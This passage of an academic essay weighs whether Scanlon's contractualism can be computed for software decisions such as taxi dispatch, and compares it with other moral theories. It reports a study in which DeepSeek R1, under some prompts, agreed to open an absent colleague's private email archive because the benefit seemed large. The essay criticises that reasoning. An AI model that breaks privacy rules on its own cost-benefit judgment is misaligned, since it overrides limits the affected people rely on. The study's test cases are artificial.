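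Someone has to choose an imaginary person's characteristics. In a dissent that Tobia quotes, Justice Stephen Breyer wrote that a court need not pretend that a 17-year-old is the statistically average person, whom he described as a working, married, 35-year-old white woman with a high school degree. According to the experiments in *How to make a reasonable person*, people start from the defendant and keep the defendant's normal characteristics, so the result depends on what they regard as normal.

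Patel and colleagues found some sign of the problem in language models. The models' answers were closer to those of men, white people, older people and people with degrees than to those of women, non-white people, younger people and people without degrees. The differences were small. For example, on a measure where 1 means an identical pattern of answers, the average similarity was 0.702 with white respondents and 0.686 with non-white respondents. The human groups differed reliably from each other on only three questions, about lawyers' fees, interest rates and the price of a permit for a demonstration. But the survey asked for quantities and didn't cover subjects such as mistaken beliefs about sexual consent, where scholars have suggested that men and women judge differently.

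Contractualism should be less vulnerable to Moran's criticism, because it considers the objections from each standpoint separately and doesn't need a single representative person. That advantage disappears if a machine uses one language model to judge how strong everyone's objections are. The machine may list the tenant, the immigrant and the former employee as separate standpoints but still weigh all their objections from much the same outlook.

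### Courts judge afterwards

Courts usually judge negligence after the harm has happened, whereas software has to act before anyone knows the outcome. Judges and jurors therefore have facts that the defendant lacked, but knowing the outcome can also distort their judgment of what was reasonable.

People also have to decide without a jury to advise them, as Menlove did about his hay. But his mistake involved one haystack, and other landholders could learn from the case, whereas a program repeats a mistake until somebody corrects it. The *Anna C* sank in January 1944, and the appeals court ruled in January 1947. Dispatch software that wrongly cancelled ten bookings a day would cancel about 11,000 in that time. Hardly anyone would sue over a missed taxi, so a court might never hear about the cancellations.

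Courts can make the firm pay for a missed interview, but money cannot undo a death. *Irreparable Injury and the Limits of the Law of Torts* argues that negligence law is incomplete for this reason, and that governments also need to regulate deadly risks directly, sometimes by requiring more precaution than a comparison of costs would justify. This argument applies strongly to the traffic software that would cause about ten deaths, so someone should review its settings before it controls any lights.

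Keating also distinguishes cases like Menlove's, in which an individual takes a risk once, from cases about repeated activities that people had time to plan. In Menlove's case, the right precaution was obvious, and the court had to decide whether it could fairly expect a man who said he had poor judgment to take it. For a repeated activity, the court examines the practice and asks how likely and how serious the harm was, and how burdensome it would have been to prevent. Applying a dispatch rule is a repeated activity, even if the software does it in a fraction of a second. The firm had plenty of time to think about the rule, so it can't excuse a bad one by saying that the decision was urgent.

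### What the taxi firm can borrow

The firm can copy several of these methods. It can hold its software to a published standard of care that doesn't depend on what the software calculates. Before it breaks a booking, it can check Hand's factors: how likely the other person is to suffer harm, how serious the harm would be, and how much the cancellation would burden the booked customer. Where the harm is grave, the firm should compare individual burdens, as Keating does, instead of converting everything into dollars.

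The firm can also build up precedents. If a dispatcher decides that the software may cancel a shopping trip to take someone with a sprained wrist to hospital, the firm can record the facts and limit the decision to similar cases. Once dispatchers have decided enough of these cases the same way, the firm can write a specific rule and announce it to customers. It can also decide in advance that an evenly balanced case goes to the person who already has a booking, which would settle the case without showing that the other person's objection was weaker.

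The firm can't program the authority of a jury or an appeals court into its software. If it simulates twelve jurors with a language model, Owen has no reason to accept their verdict, especially if all twelve share the same outlook. He needs to present his side to someone who doesn't depend on the firm's approval and can overrule the software. Because the software repeats its mistakes, that person should also be able to suspend a rule while considering a complaint, and to require the firm to compensate everyone the rule has affected, including those who never complained. Until someone has those powers, the firm should let the software decide only the cases that its published rules clearly cover, and have a dispatcher on duty for the rest.

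## Whether the test can be computed

The taxi firm's dispatcher can handle requests that the published rules don't cover, but somebody still has to work out what those rules should be. The intractability objection is that Scanlon's test makes this work too demanding. How serious the objection is depends on which part of the work is demanding.

Suppose the designer has settled the disputes about numbers and risk, and uses Suikkanen's procedure, which picks the principle whose strongest individual objection is weakest. The program then has five jobs:

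1. List the possible principles.
2. List the standpoints that people could occupy under them.
3. Estimate how heavily each principle would burden someone in each standpoint.
4. Compare the burdens.
5. Search for better principles that are missing from the list.

### Comparing a million burdens

Comparing the burdens takes little computation. Suppose the firm has listed 1,000 principles and 1,000 standpoints and has filled in the table of a million burdens. Finding the heaviest burden under one principle takes 999 comparisons, or 999,000 for all 1,000 principles. Finding the lightest of those 1,000 results takes another 999. A laptop that makes a billion comparisons per second would finish in about a thousandth of a second.

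This method works only if all burdens are on a single scale. If some can't be compared, then for each entry in the table, the program has to check how every alternative principle would burden people in all 1,000 standpoints. That is about a trillion comparisons, which would take 17 minutes on the same laptop. The wait isn't a problem for the firm, because it can run the program before any customer calls.

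Filling in the table takes much longer. At an hour per entry, it would take one person about 500 years of full-time work. At ten seconds per entry, a language model would take 116 days, or less than three hours if the firm ran 1,000 copies at once. Time alone is therefore not a serious obstacle, though quick estimates may be bad.

### How the number of principles grows

A list of 1,000 principles may not include the best one. Suppose the firm thinks five yes-or-no questions matter when it considers breaking a booking: whether someone is badly hurt, whether every other car is busy, whether an ambulance would come too late, whether the booked customer has had an hour's notice, and whether that customer is only going shopping. The answers can combine to give 32 situations, and a principle could permit or forbid breaking the booking in each one, so there are 2^32 possible principles, or about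 4.3 billion. In general, k questions give 2^k situations and 2^(2^k) principles.

| Questions | Situations | All possible principles | Principles with one simple exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 9 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 | 27 |
| 5 | 32 | about 4.3 billion | 243 |
| 6 | 64 | about 18 billion billion | 729 |
| 10 | 1,024 | a number with 309 digits | 59,049 |

With six questions, a computer that listed a billion principles per second would need about 585 years to list them all.

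If the firm could consider each situation separately, it would avoid this explosion and have only 32 decisions to make. But Scanlon tests principles rather than single acts, partly because a principle's effects can't be neatly separated by situation. One exception to a booking rule might hardly affect customers' confidence, while thirty might make a booking worthless. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) describes a similar problem at a salad bar. Someone who takes every ingredient they like will be quick, but may end up with flavors that clash, such as sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple. To be certain of making the best salad from 30 ingredients, they would have to imagine more than a billion combinations, which would take about 34 years at one per second. A firm deciding which of 30 possible exceptions to allow would have as many combinations to consider.

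Most of the 4.3 billion principles are absurd. For example, some let the firm break a booking for a badly hurt person, but not if an ambulance would also come too late. The firm can exclude all principles like this by requiring that an additional reason to break a booking never makes a permitted break forbidden, which leaves 7,581 principles. Alternatively, it could consider only principles with one simple exception, for which each question must be answered yes, must be answered no, or doesn't matter. The last column of the table counts these principles.

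Contractualists can defend such restrictions, because customers would find it hard to rely on a rule with 32 unrelated answers. But a restriction may also exclude a sensible answer. An hour's notice normally makes a cancellation easier to justify, yet it can make one harder to justify if the firm could have used that hour to borrow a car.

Even with a shorter list, the program can reject a principle conclusively if the burdens are accurate, but it can accept one only provisionally. If Owen can reject a principle because a better alternative exists, adding more alternatives won't remove his objection. But a principle that survives may fail once somebody adds an alternative the program never considered, as when Gilabert added an enforced tax to the options facing two donors.

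### Quick to check but slow to find

*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. If someone proposes a group, a computer can easily check its 44,850 pairs. But nobody knows a much faster way to find such a group than trying every possible one.

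NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, and P is the class of yes-or-no problems it can quickly solve. "Quickly" means the time required grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. A problem is NP-hard if a quick method for solving it would provide a quick method for solving every problem in NP.

Finding the least objectionable principle can be NP-hard even when it affects only two people. Suppose an airport has to send each of its regular night flights over either Asha's house or Ben's, and wants to minimize the noise for whoever gets more of it. The noise from different flights may be added together when it falls on the same person. If five flights have noise levels of 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4, a sensible shortcut is to start with the loudest and send each flight over whoever has had less noise so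 far. This leaves one person with 17 and the other with 13. The best routing sends the two loudest flights over one house and the remaining three over the other, so that Asha and Ben get 15 each.

Five flights have 32 routings, but a hundred have about 10^30. A computer that tried a billion routings per second would take about 40 trillion years to try them all. The best known methods for the general problem would reduce this to roughly 13 days, but they would take 40 trillion years for 200 flights.

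NP-hardness is less of a problem for contractualism than it sounds, because it concerns the worst cases, which here require extremely precise burdens. If the airport rounds each noise level to a whole number from 1 to 100, a program can find the best routing for 200 flights in a few million steps. Rounding may not be enough if there are many flight paths instead of two. The shortcut is also fairly accurate, since it never gives anyone more than seven-sixths of the lowest burden the airport could have achieved. The person with 17 can still object that nobody needs to bear more than 15. But if only a *much* greater burden is a ground for rejection, as Parfit's wording suggests, the shortcut may be good enough.

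Under contractualism, a sound objection can be easier to prove than the absence of one. Asha can prove her objection by describing a better routing, which anyone can check with simple addition. To prove that nobody can reject a routing, the airport has to show that no better one exists, and nobody knows a method that always gives a short proof of this. A firm or airport that can't search every alternative should therefore publish its rule and let people propose better ones, which its software can check quickly.

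### What depends on P and NP being different

The claim that NP-hard problems lack quick solutions assumes that P and NP are different, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. Fortnow points out that even if they are different, existing programs may work perfectly well on the problems people care about.

Some hardness results relied on a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It says that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic problem in NP, must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) lists several consequences of the hypothesis. For example, the hypothesis implied that nobody could do much better than the obvious method of finding a group of mutual friends of a given size.

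In October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. Arguments that rely on the hypothesis to show that a moral problem is intractable therefore fail, although their conclusions could still be true. Arguments that assume only that P differs from NP are unaffected.

The refutation doesn't help the airport either. The new algorithm solves 3-SAT and closely related problems, but offers nothing new for Subset Sum, which includes the choice between Asha's house and Ben's as a special case. It also has no practical use for 3-SAT. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm searches through every possibility on any input small enough to fit in a computer's memory. Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) predicts that no version of it will ever beat the standard method that practical solvers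 use.

### What a faster computer cannot find out

The firm's program also needs information about how people would live under rules that nobody has tried. For example, customers who had lost confidence in their bookings might start booking two taxis at once, which would leave fewer cars for everybody else. Because Scanlon's reasons are generic, the program doesn't need data on every customer's tastes. But the firm would still have to ask customers or run a trial to find out whether they would double-book, and more computing can't replace either.

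Estimation errors are especially damaging in a test that compares principles by their heaviest burdens. Suppose one principle would put a burden of 5 on people in all 1,000 standpoints, and another would put 6.5 on people in one standpoint and nothing on the rest. The test should choose the first principle, because its heaviest burden is smaller. But if each estimate contains an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1, the largest of the 1,000 errors will be about 3.2 on average, and the heaviest burden under the first principle will appear to be about 8.2. The heaviest under the second will appear to be about 6.5, so the program will usually choose the wrong principle.

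The firm could make 100 independent estimates of each burden and average them. This would reduce the typical error to a tenth of its size, and the heaviest burden under the first principle would then appear to be about 5.3. But even with 1,000 copies of the language model, the work would take about 12 days instead of three hours. Averaging also wouldn't correct errors that are consistent rather than random, such as the model always underestimating how much a cancelled taxi matters to people who can't drive.

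### Choosing how much to compute

Levine and colleagues' approximations to an ideal agreement belong to an approach called resource-rational contractualism, which began as a theory of human psychology. In *Resource-rational contractualism*, Levine, Chater and colleagues start from the idea that the best moral judgments are those that rational bargainers would agree to. People can't negotiate every interaction, so according to the theory they use shortcuts to find arrangements that benefit everyone.

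In the version for AI, which Levine and colleagues revised in 2026, a system can choose among several methods. These include:

- **Actual bargaining:** The people affected, or their representatives, negotiate. A citizens' assembly is one example.
- **Virtual bargaining:** The system simulates what the people affected by this particular case would agree to. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, in *When rules are over-ruled*, had proposed this as a method that people use in moral judgment.
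- **Universalization:** The system simulates what would happen if everyone followed a certain rule, and judges the result by a criterion chosen in advance.
- **Cached rules:** The system applies a rule that it has stored from earlier bargaining, real or simulated.

A cached rule takes very little computing, but it is reliable only while the relevant facts stay the same. If a town's ambulances become much faster, the taxi firm may have less reason to break bookings in emergencies. The system could then return to a method that takes more computing and use the result to write a new rule.

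To decide which method to use, Levine and colleagues suggest a formula. They measure the benefit of an arrangement by the product of everyone's gains, known as the Nash product. A system should choose the method with the highest expected value of

(gain to person 1 × gain to person 2 × … × gain to person N) − cost of the method.

Applying the test involves computing, storing rules and collecting information, all of which use resources. Simulating a negotiation is therefore worthwhile only if it improves the expected agreement enough to justify the resources it uses.

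The formula is flawed because its ranking of methods can change with the units used to measure gains. Suppose a cached rule would give two customers gains of 2 and 3, for a product of 6, and the formula subtracts 1 for applying it. A simulated negotiation would give them gains of 2 and 4, for a product of 8, but the formula subtracts 5. The rule scores 5 and the simulation 3. Now suppose the designer measures the same gains in units half as large, so that all four gains double. The products become 24 and 32, and the simulation scores 27 to the rule's 23, even though nothing about the customers or the methods has changed.

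The Nash product normally ranks methods the same way whatever units are used for each person's utility, because changing one person's units multiplies every product by the same amount. Subtracting a penalty for computation removes this advantage. The designer could restore it by using the logarithm of the product, since a change of units would then add the same amount to every method's score. Someone would still have to decide how much computation a given improvement is worth.

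The system must also predict how much a simulation would improve the agreement before running it. Levine and colleagues mostly leave this problem to future work, but suggest training systems with rewards for both accuracy and efficiency.

### An experiment with four prompts

Levine and colleagues tested whether prompting could make language models trade accuracy against effort. They first developed their prompts on 130 stories in which a wealthy stranger offers a man called Hank money to do something to his neighbour's property while the neighbour is away. In a "hard" story, the stranger offers $1 million if Hank replaces one flower in a flowerbed with a plastic one, and in an "easy" story, he offers ten cents if Hank pours concrete down the drains.

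For the main test, the researchers used a language model to help write 120 easy and 120 hard cases about AI agents. In one hard case, a project assistant needs a work email from the private archive of Chloe, a colleague of its director, who is away and can't be reached. Opening the archive would break a rule about private communications, but the project's success would bring the team, including Chloe, $1.2 million in bonuses and two years of job security. In the easy cases, breaking a rule would bring a small benefit to one person and do much more harm.

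The researchers gave these cases to four models from 2025: DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. They used four prompts and measured effort by counting output tokens, the word fragments a model produces.

| Prompt | Easy cases | Hard cases | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer yes or no | Nearly perfect | Fairly accurate | Very few |
| Apply obvious rules | Nearly perfect | Low accuracy | Few |
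| Simulate a negotiation | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect | Most |
| Choose between rules and negotiation | Nearly perfect | Between the results for rules and negotiation | In between |

Under the last prompt, the models were supposed to apply a rule if the case was ordinary or the stakes were low, and to simulate a negotiation if the case was unusual and the stakes were at least moderate. The models usually followed rules in the easy cases and simulated negotiations more often in the hard ones. This prompt helped o4-mini, the smallest model, the most. In Chloe's case, DeepSeek R1 refused to open the archive when it gave a bare answer or applied rules, but agreed to open it under the other two prompts.

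The experiment shows that a prompt can direct effort towards the cases that need it, but not that a model can approximate a calculation too large to perform. Even the prompt that used the most computation required only one response. "Simulating a negotiation" meant writing a few paragraphs about what each person would probably say.

The cases also make the task easier than it looks. The correct answer, by the researchers' standard of mutual benefit, was to break the rule in every hard case and keep it in every easy one. A program that always kept the rule would therefore get half of the 240 cases right, and one that only checked whether the benefit was large and shared could get all of them right. Levine and colleagues say future tests should include a wider range of moral conflicts and cases more like those AI agents face.

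### Mutual benefit and reasonable rejection

Chloe's case might have a different answer under Scanlon's test. The models negotiated under instructions to ignore prior assumptions about rights and to assume that their answer would not necessarily set a precedent. A follower of Scanlon would instead consider what it would be like to live under a principle that lets an assistant open a private archive whenever it calculates that the owner would agree. People in Chloe's position would then have privacy only until an assistant calculated that there was a good enough reason to look. They might be able to reject that principle, even if Chloe would gladly have shared this email.

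The assistant is also working for David, who would benefit from the answer it gives on Chloe's behalf. *Justice, egocentrism, and resource-rational contractualism* (Mullen and Bauman, 2026) points to research on how egocentrism and other limits affect people's ability to simulate negotiations. A language model has no bonus at stake, but its designers may have trained it to help the person it works for. Universalization would come closer to Scanlon's test, since it involves considering what happens when everyone follows a rule, but the experiment didn't include it.

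Mutual benefit gives even less guidance when somebody has to lose. If Ruth has promised Owen a lift and her neighbour then cuts his hand, no choice of where to drive benefits both men. If we count the lift as already Owen's, he gains nothing by giving it up. The two men might have agreed to an exception for emergencies before either knew who would need it, but then someone has to explain why that agreement counts rather than the one they would make now. Scanlon's test doesn't require everyone to gain, so Ruth can use it to judge Owen's objection weaker than the neighbour's.

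Levine and colleagues recognise that contractualism could have a different aim, such as one based on reasonable rejection, and think much of their approach would still work. This seems right as far as saving effort goes. The firm could use Scanlon's test to work out rules in advance, store them, and reserve a longer comparison for unusual and serious cases. With stored rules, the software could respond fast enough to help a neighbour who is bleeding.

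### What an approximation is supposed to approximate

We can judge an approximation only if we know what it is meant to approximate. We can say that the airport's shortcut came within 2 of the best routing because the best routing has a definite value, 15. But the ex ante and ex post views disagree about the city's new traffic lights, so two programmers could each approximate one of these views almost perfectly and still give the city opposite advice. Faster computers would improve each approximation but would not resolve the disagreement between the views.

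The same problem affects how we measure accuracy. To check an approximation to Scanlon's theory, researchers need some cases with known answers. If several conflicting principles survive the test, as when pain and confinement can't be compared, the researchers would have to choose which answer to mark correct. A model could then learn their choice and score perfectly, and no one could tell from the score that the theory had left the question open.

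Researchers can still measure a program's accuracy in cases where all reasonable versions of contractualism agree, such as whether to cancel a shopping trip to save someone's life. A program that gets these cases wrong is a poor approximation of every version.

Fast computation can also help identify these cases. The designer of the traffic system had at least seven matters to settle. If each had only two options, there would be 128 versions of the test, and a laptop could apply them all to a table of a million burdens in a fraction of a second. Some versions would need new estimates first. If all 128 allow the software to break a booking for someone who is bleeding badly, the firm can adopt that rule without choosing between them. But suppose 70 versions permit breaking a booking for a sprained wrist and 58 forbid it. That majority is not evidence that the firm may do so, because nothing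 shows that the versions are equally likely to be right. The firm would still have to decide which versions to accept and give Owen its reasons.

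## Whether other moral theories do better

Switching to another moral theory would help a firm that has to choose among 128 versions of contractualism only if that theory were free of the same problems. The main candidates are utilitarianism, Ross's list of duties, Kantian ethics and virtue ethics. Immanuel Kant held that you should act only on a maxim (the principle behind your act) that you could will everyone to act on. Virtue ethicists start from character and ask what an honest, just or compassionate person would do.

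### Hard problems for every theory

Stenseke, who used the salad bar to show how quickly combinations multiply, wanted to find out what kinds of moral machine are possible. He took typical problems from three families of moral theory: consequentialism, which judges acts by their outcomes and includes utilitarianism; deontology, which judges acts by rules or duties; and virtue ethics. He stated the problems mathematically and collected results from computer science about how hard they are to solve.

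Stenseke's simplest consequentialist machine can look up the value of any outcome, so choosing the best of ten actions takes ten look-ups. But if the machine can combine actions, it has 1,023 possible plans, and if their order matters, it has 9,864,100. A real machine would also have to predict the outcomes. One common tool for this is a Bayesian network, a diagram of which events make others more or less likely. In Stenseke's example, a public holiday affects how many operators are working at a station, which affects how stressed they are and how likely a runaway trolley is. A network this small is easy to handle, but calculating an exact probability in an arbitrary network is NP-hard, and so is approximating it. If the machine sees only part of its surroundings and has to consider effects without a time limit, finding the best policy is undecidable, meaning no program can do it in every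 case, however long it runs.

Stenseke's analysis of deontology begins with the Golden Rule. If I have two possible actions and five preferences about how others treat me, I need ten checks to see which actions I would accept from someone else. If I instead consult all eight billion people, with five preferences each, I need 80 billion checks. A laptop that makes a billion checks per second could finish in 80 seconds, but nobody could collect the data.

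The problem gets harder if the machine has to find a Nash equilibrium, which here means a set of rules that each person would have a selfish reason to follow as long as everyone else did. Finding the equilibrium with the highest total benefit is NP-hard, and so is deciding whether any equilibrium gives everyone at least a certain amount. A utilitarian would want to solve the first problem and a contractualist something like the second, so neither has an advantage here. Some logics for reasoning about obligations also pose computational problems, and Stenseke cites one in which it is undecidable whether a set of statements is consistent.

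He treats virtue ethics as a problem of learning from examples. The main obstacle is the No Free Lunch theorems. Suppose each of three days is either sunny or rainy, which gives eight possible histories. Any method of predicting the weather will be right every day in exactly one history and wrong every day in exactly one other. Averaged over all eight histories, every method does equally well. A learner therefore has to start with some assumption about which patterns are likely.

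We can see how much such an assumption matters by applying a formula that Stenseke gives for the number of examples a learner needs:

n = (1/ε) × ln(N/δ)

N is the number of candidate rules, ε is the error rate we will tolerate, and δ is the chance that the learner does worse than that. Suppose the taxi firm wants its software to learn from a virtuous dispatcher whose decisions depend on ten yes-or-no questions. If the firm assumes that the dispatcher follows a rule with one simple exception, N is 59,049. About 280 randomly chosen decisions are then enough for a 95% chance of learning a rule that is wrong at most 5% of the time. If the firm assumes nothing about the rule, the formula gives about 14,000 decisions, although ten yes-or-no questions allow only 1,024 different situations.

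Stenseke concludes from these results that "perfect moral machines are impossible". This is right if a perfect machine must find the exact best answer to every possible problem. But most of the results concern worst cases, and he acknowledges that hardness matters little when the input is small. Four actions give only 15 combinations. He also considers the reply that morality requires permissible acts rather than optimal ones, but sets it aside because someone would have to say how far from the best is still permissible. That is a fair answer for a utilitarian, but it is less convincing for a ban on torture, which a machine can obey without optimizing anything.

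Stenseke rejects the common view that rules are always easier to compute than consequences. He cites a 2020 analysis by Lindner and colleagues, who found that a program can quickly check a plan against a deontological standard, but that checking it against a utilitarian one is probably harder than any problem in NP. However, the quick check assumes that someone already knows which acts are wrong.

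Contractualism isn't one of his three main theories, and he mentions it only briefly, as one way of justifying general rules. *Bounded Morality* (2026) has since given it a formula, which totals the welfare of each person the machine considers over a certain period, discounting later welfare, and scores an intervention by the lowest total. The paper recommends considering a few people but looking far ahead for each of them, and says this is workable for small, high-stakes decisions.

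Ruth's choice between Owen and the neighbour is that kind of decision, but the formula can fail to distinguish between her options. If the machine also considers Ruth's grandmother, who is dying and will have the lowest welfare whatever Ruth does, every option gets the same score, even though the neighbour has a strong objection to one of them. The formula measures how badly off someone is under a single intervention, whereas Scanlon's test depends on how strongly someone can object to a principle.

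Marcos-Vidal and colleagues call virtual bargaining a "tractable bridge" between contractualism and working software. That may be true of the cases their robot faces, but it doesn't show how the difficulty grows with the number of people or principles.

No theory avoids the problem of time. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) argues that a machine isn't moral if it deliberates so long that it nearly always does nothing. Contractualists can at least do much of their work in advance, because they compare the general effects of principles, while a utilitarian who judges acts separately has to forecast each one's effects. Kantians have less to do than either, because they imagine one world in which everyone acts on a maxim and don't have to compare it with every alternative. Ross's list of duties is the quickest to check, but only because he leaves weighing them to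 judgment.

### What utilitarians cannot know

Forecasting the effects of an act may be impossible even with unlimited computing power. James Lenman argued in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000) that we know almost nothing about the total consequences of what we do. In his example, a bandit in ancient Germany spares a pregnant woman who turns out to be a distant ancestor of Hitler. Ordinary acts can have effects on that scale too. If Ruth drives to the hospital instead of to Owen's interview, she slightly delays other drivers. Some of them will conceive different children as a result, and those children will have different descendants.

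In *Cluelessness* (2016), the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves answered part of this argument. She argued that we have no more reason to think that Ruth's trip to the hospital will lead to a future tyrant than that her trip to the interview will. These possibilities cancel out when we calculate expected welfare, so we can decide based on the effects we can foresee. But Greaves thought this answer fails when there are systematic reasons on both sides. Giving money to prevent malaria, for example, will predictably affect population size, which may have large good and bad effects that we don't know how to weigh.

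Contractualists can also use Greaves's answer about Ruth. Nobody can reject a principle because following it might happen to produce a tyrant, since any other principle might do the same. But contractualists also have no easy answer about the malaria charity, because future people will have to live with the effects of whichever principles we follow now.

Cluelessness doesn't make utilitarianism indeterminate. Even if Lenman is right, one of Ruth's options leads to more welfare, and we just can't find out which. Comparisons of welfare between people are a greater threat, because there may be no fact about how one person's welfare compares with another's. The economist Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that no observation could show that one person's satisfaction is greater than another's. Contractualists also have to compare people's burdens, but they may need less information, as the three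 rules for routing the airport's night flights illustrate. The table below gives the burdens on Asha, Ben and Cleo on the original scale and on two others, which use the squares and square roots of the original numbers.

| Rule | Burdens | Total | Total of squares | Total of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 9, 1, 1 | 11 | 83 | 5.0 |
| P2 | 4, 5, 2 | 11 | 45 | 5.7 |
| P3 | 3, 3, 6 | 12 | 54 | 5.9 |

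All three scales rank the burdens in the same order and differ only in how much heavier one burden is than another. Yet someone who minimizes the total burden is undecided between P1 and P2 on the original scale, prefers P2 on the second and prefers P1 on the third. Someone who minimizes the greatest individual burden chooses P2 on all three. But contractualists lose this advantage if they ignore small differences between burdens or let several lesser burdens counterbalance a greater one.

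### A target that nobody can reach

Utilitarianism has a real advantage here. Once someone has decided what welfare is, how to compare it between people and how to add it up, every choice has a best option, or several equally good ones, even if nobody can identify them. If two utilitarians have made the same decisions about welfare but disagree about the city's new traffic lights, at least one of them has made a wrong forecast, and better evidence could show which. An ex ante contractualist and an ex post contractualist would still disagree even if they agreed about every effect. The utilitarian's best option also gives researchers a standard for measuring shortcuts.

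A contractualist who has settled the disputed questions about numbers and risk has a definite target too, but utilitarians have fewer questions to settle. They don't have to decide whether to compare people in pairs, and the amounts of welfare they assign already determine how many injuries are as bad as a death.

In *Hooker's Rule-Consequentialism and Scanlon's Contractualism*, Suikkanen lists several choices that rule-consequentialists have to make. They judge acts by the moral code that would have the best consequences if people adopted it, and they can count total or average welfare, or give extra weight to the worst off. They can also count actual or expected results. Suppose Jake turns on a light and faulty wiring causes an explosion that kills two people next door. A consequentialist who counts actual results has to say that Jake acted wrongly, but one who counts expected results doesn't.

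Brad Hooker, the best-known defender of rule-consequentialism, also has to say how many people would adopt the code. He chooses 90% of each new generation and concedes that any figure is somewhat arbitrary. So rule-consequentialism is underdetermined in much the same way as Scanlon's theory. It is mainly the simpler forms of utilitarianism that have the advantage of a definite target.

### Maxims, duties and virtues

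Kantians have a different difficulty, which is deciding how to describe the maxim. Suppose a taxi driver sets off at five in the morning to avoid the traffic. If everyone did that, there would be traffic at five, so the maxim seems to fail. If we describe the driver as starting work at a time that suits her, the maxim passes. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe complained in 1958 that Kant's test is useless until someone says which descriptions of an act are relevant.

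Kantians can reply that the maxim has to be the one the person really acts on. Ruth can't excuse herself with a maxim about breaking promises on Tuesdays if she doesn't care what day it is. This limits the problem, but it doesn't help with the driver who leaves early, because he does want to avoid the traffic. Contractualists also disagree about how finely to describe a principle, but they can handle this case easily, because a principle that lets people leave early doesn't burden anyone enough to justify rejecting it.

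Ross did not rank the duties he listed. He thought one duty really is stronger in each case, but that we can only form an opinion about which. Two of his followers could therefore agree about all the facts and duties in Ruth's case and still disagree about the verdict. They would have no test like Scanlon's to help them resolve it.

Virtuous people may disagree too. Rosalind Hursthouse, a leading defender of virtue ethics, allows that two virtuous people might act differently in the same dilemma and both act well. An individual can accept this, but it is awkward for a firm whose customers expect to be treated alike. Suppose 100 admirable dispatchers consider a case involving a sprained wrist, and 60 would cancel the booking while 40 would not. Any rule the firm adopts for the case will match the judgment of at most 60 of them. The firm could follow the majority, but it would then be deciding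 by vote rather than by imitating a virtuous person.

### Whether "welfare" and "virtue" are clearer than "reasonable"

Utilitarians have the best answer to the circularity objection. If welfare is pleasure and the absence of pain, we can say how much someone has without using moral ideas. But many utilitarians find that definition too simple. The economist John Harsanyi, for instance, left sadistic and envious preferences out of his calculations, and it is hard to explain why without saying they are morally wrong in some way. Counting everyone's welfare equally is also a moral decision, as is Scanlon's requirement that similar reasons of different people count equally.

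Kant's idea of rational willing also starts without much moral content. We can see why a false promise to repay a loan fails his test without knowing that lying is wrong. Moral content is more likely to enter when someone chooses how to describe the maxim. It also enters when Kantians use another of his formulas, which forbids treating people merely as means, because they have to decide what counts as respecting someone.

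"Virtue" has more moral content than "reasonable". Words for virtues and vices, such as "generous" and "selfish", raise the same difficulty as "cruel", and Stenseke points out that philosophers disagree about whether we can separate what these words describe from the evaluation they carry. If a machine learns courage from labelled examples, whoever labels them has to decide which acts were courageous and which were reckless. Virtue ethicists can try to define virtues as the traits people need to flourish, but they then have to say whether a successful cheat is flourishing.

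Rule-consequentialism is the most revealing comparison because it is so similar to contractualism. Suikkanen observes that rule-consequentialists need a theory of what is valuable, just as contractualists need a theory of which reasons count and how much. He argues that we can translate each theory into the other. If a rule-consequentialist says that a code is best because it produces the most welfare, a contractualist can treat the lower welfare under other codes as sufficient reason to reject them. Hooker and Scanlon also both adjust their theories to fit the moral convictions they hold after careful reflection. If this makes Scanlon's theory circular, it seems to make Hooker's circular too. The circularity objection does not apply to a utilitarian who adds up pleasure and accepts whatever follows.

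Hooker thought circularity was a problem only for contractualists who test one principle while holding others fixed, since the fixed principles may determine the result. Suikkanen agrees that it is better to compare whole moral codes. But this takes much more computation. Suppose morality has 20 areas, such as promising and privacy, with ten possible principles for each. Testing one area at a time involves 200 principles, though we might have to go through them more than once. Comparing whole codes involves 10^20 combinations, which would take more than 3,000 years at a billion per second. Someone would still have to decide which burdens count and how heavy they are.

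The redundancy objection also applies to some of the rivals. A virtuous person refuses to torture because torture is cruel, so its cruelty seems to explain why it is wrong, and the virtuous person's refusal adds nothing to the explanation. The same goes for the Kantian claim that nobody could will everyone to torture. Utilitarianism does better, since the pain of torture is directly part of what makes the outcome worse. Ross's theory does too, because it treats the duty not to injure people as basic.

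### How language models reason under each theory

A theory with clearer terms might also be easier for a language model to apply. *MoReBench*, published in October 2025, tests this with MoReBench-Theory, a set of 150 scenarios, 30 for each of five theories. For each scenario, experts wrote at least 20 criteria and weighted each from -3 to +3. A response scores 100% if it meets every criterion with a positive weight and none with a negative weight. Another language model grades the responses against these criteria.

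The researchers gave 14 models a definition of the relevant theory with each scenario. They scored both the reasoning each model produced before answering and its final answer.

| Theory | Mean score for reasoning | Lowest and highest | Mean score for final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kantian deontology | 65.9% | 44.6% to 75.4% | 77.4% |
| Benthamite act utilitarianism | 64.8% | 33.3% to 79.0% | 76.0% |
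| Scanlonian contractualism | 62.6% | 41.3% to 72.0% | 73.1% |
| Aristotelian virtue ethics | 58.0% | 27.9% to 74.7% | 73.5% |
| Gauthierian contractarianism | 56.7% | 27.3% to 72.2% | 68.8% |

Models scored in the middle for reasoning under contractualism, and slightly lower for final answers than they did under virtue ethics. The researchers found that models reasoned significantly better under Kantian and utilitarian theories than under virtue ethics and contractarianism. They suggest that models may have seen more academic writing about the first two, or that training on human preferences may favour them.

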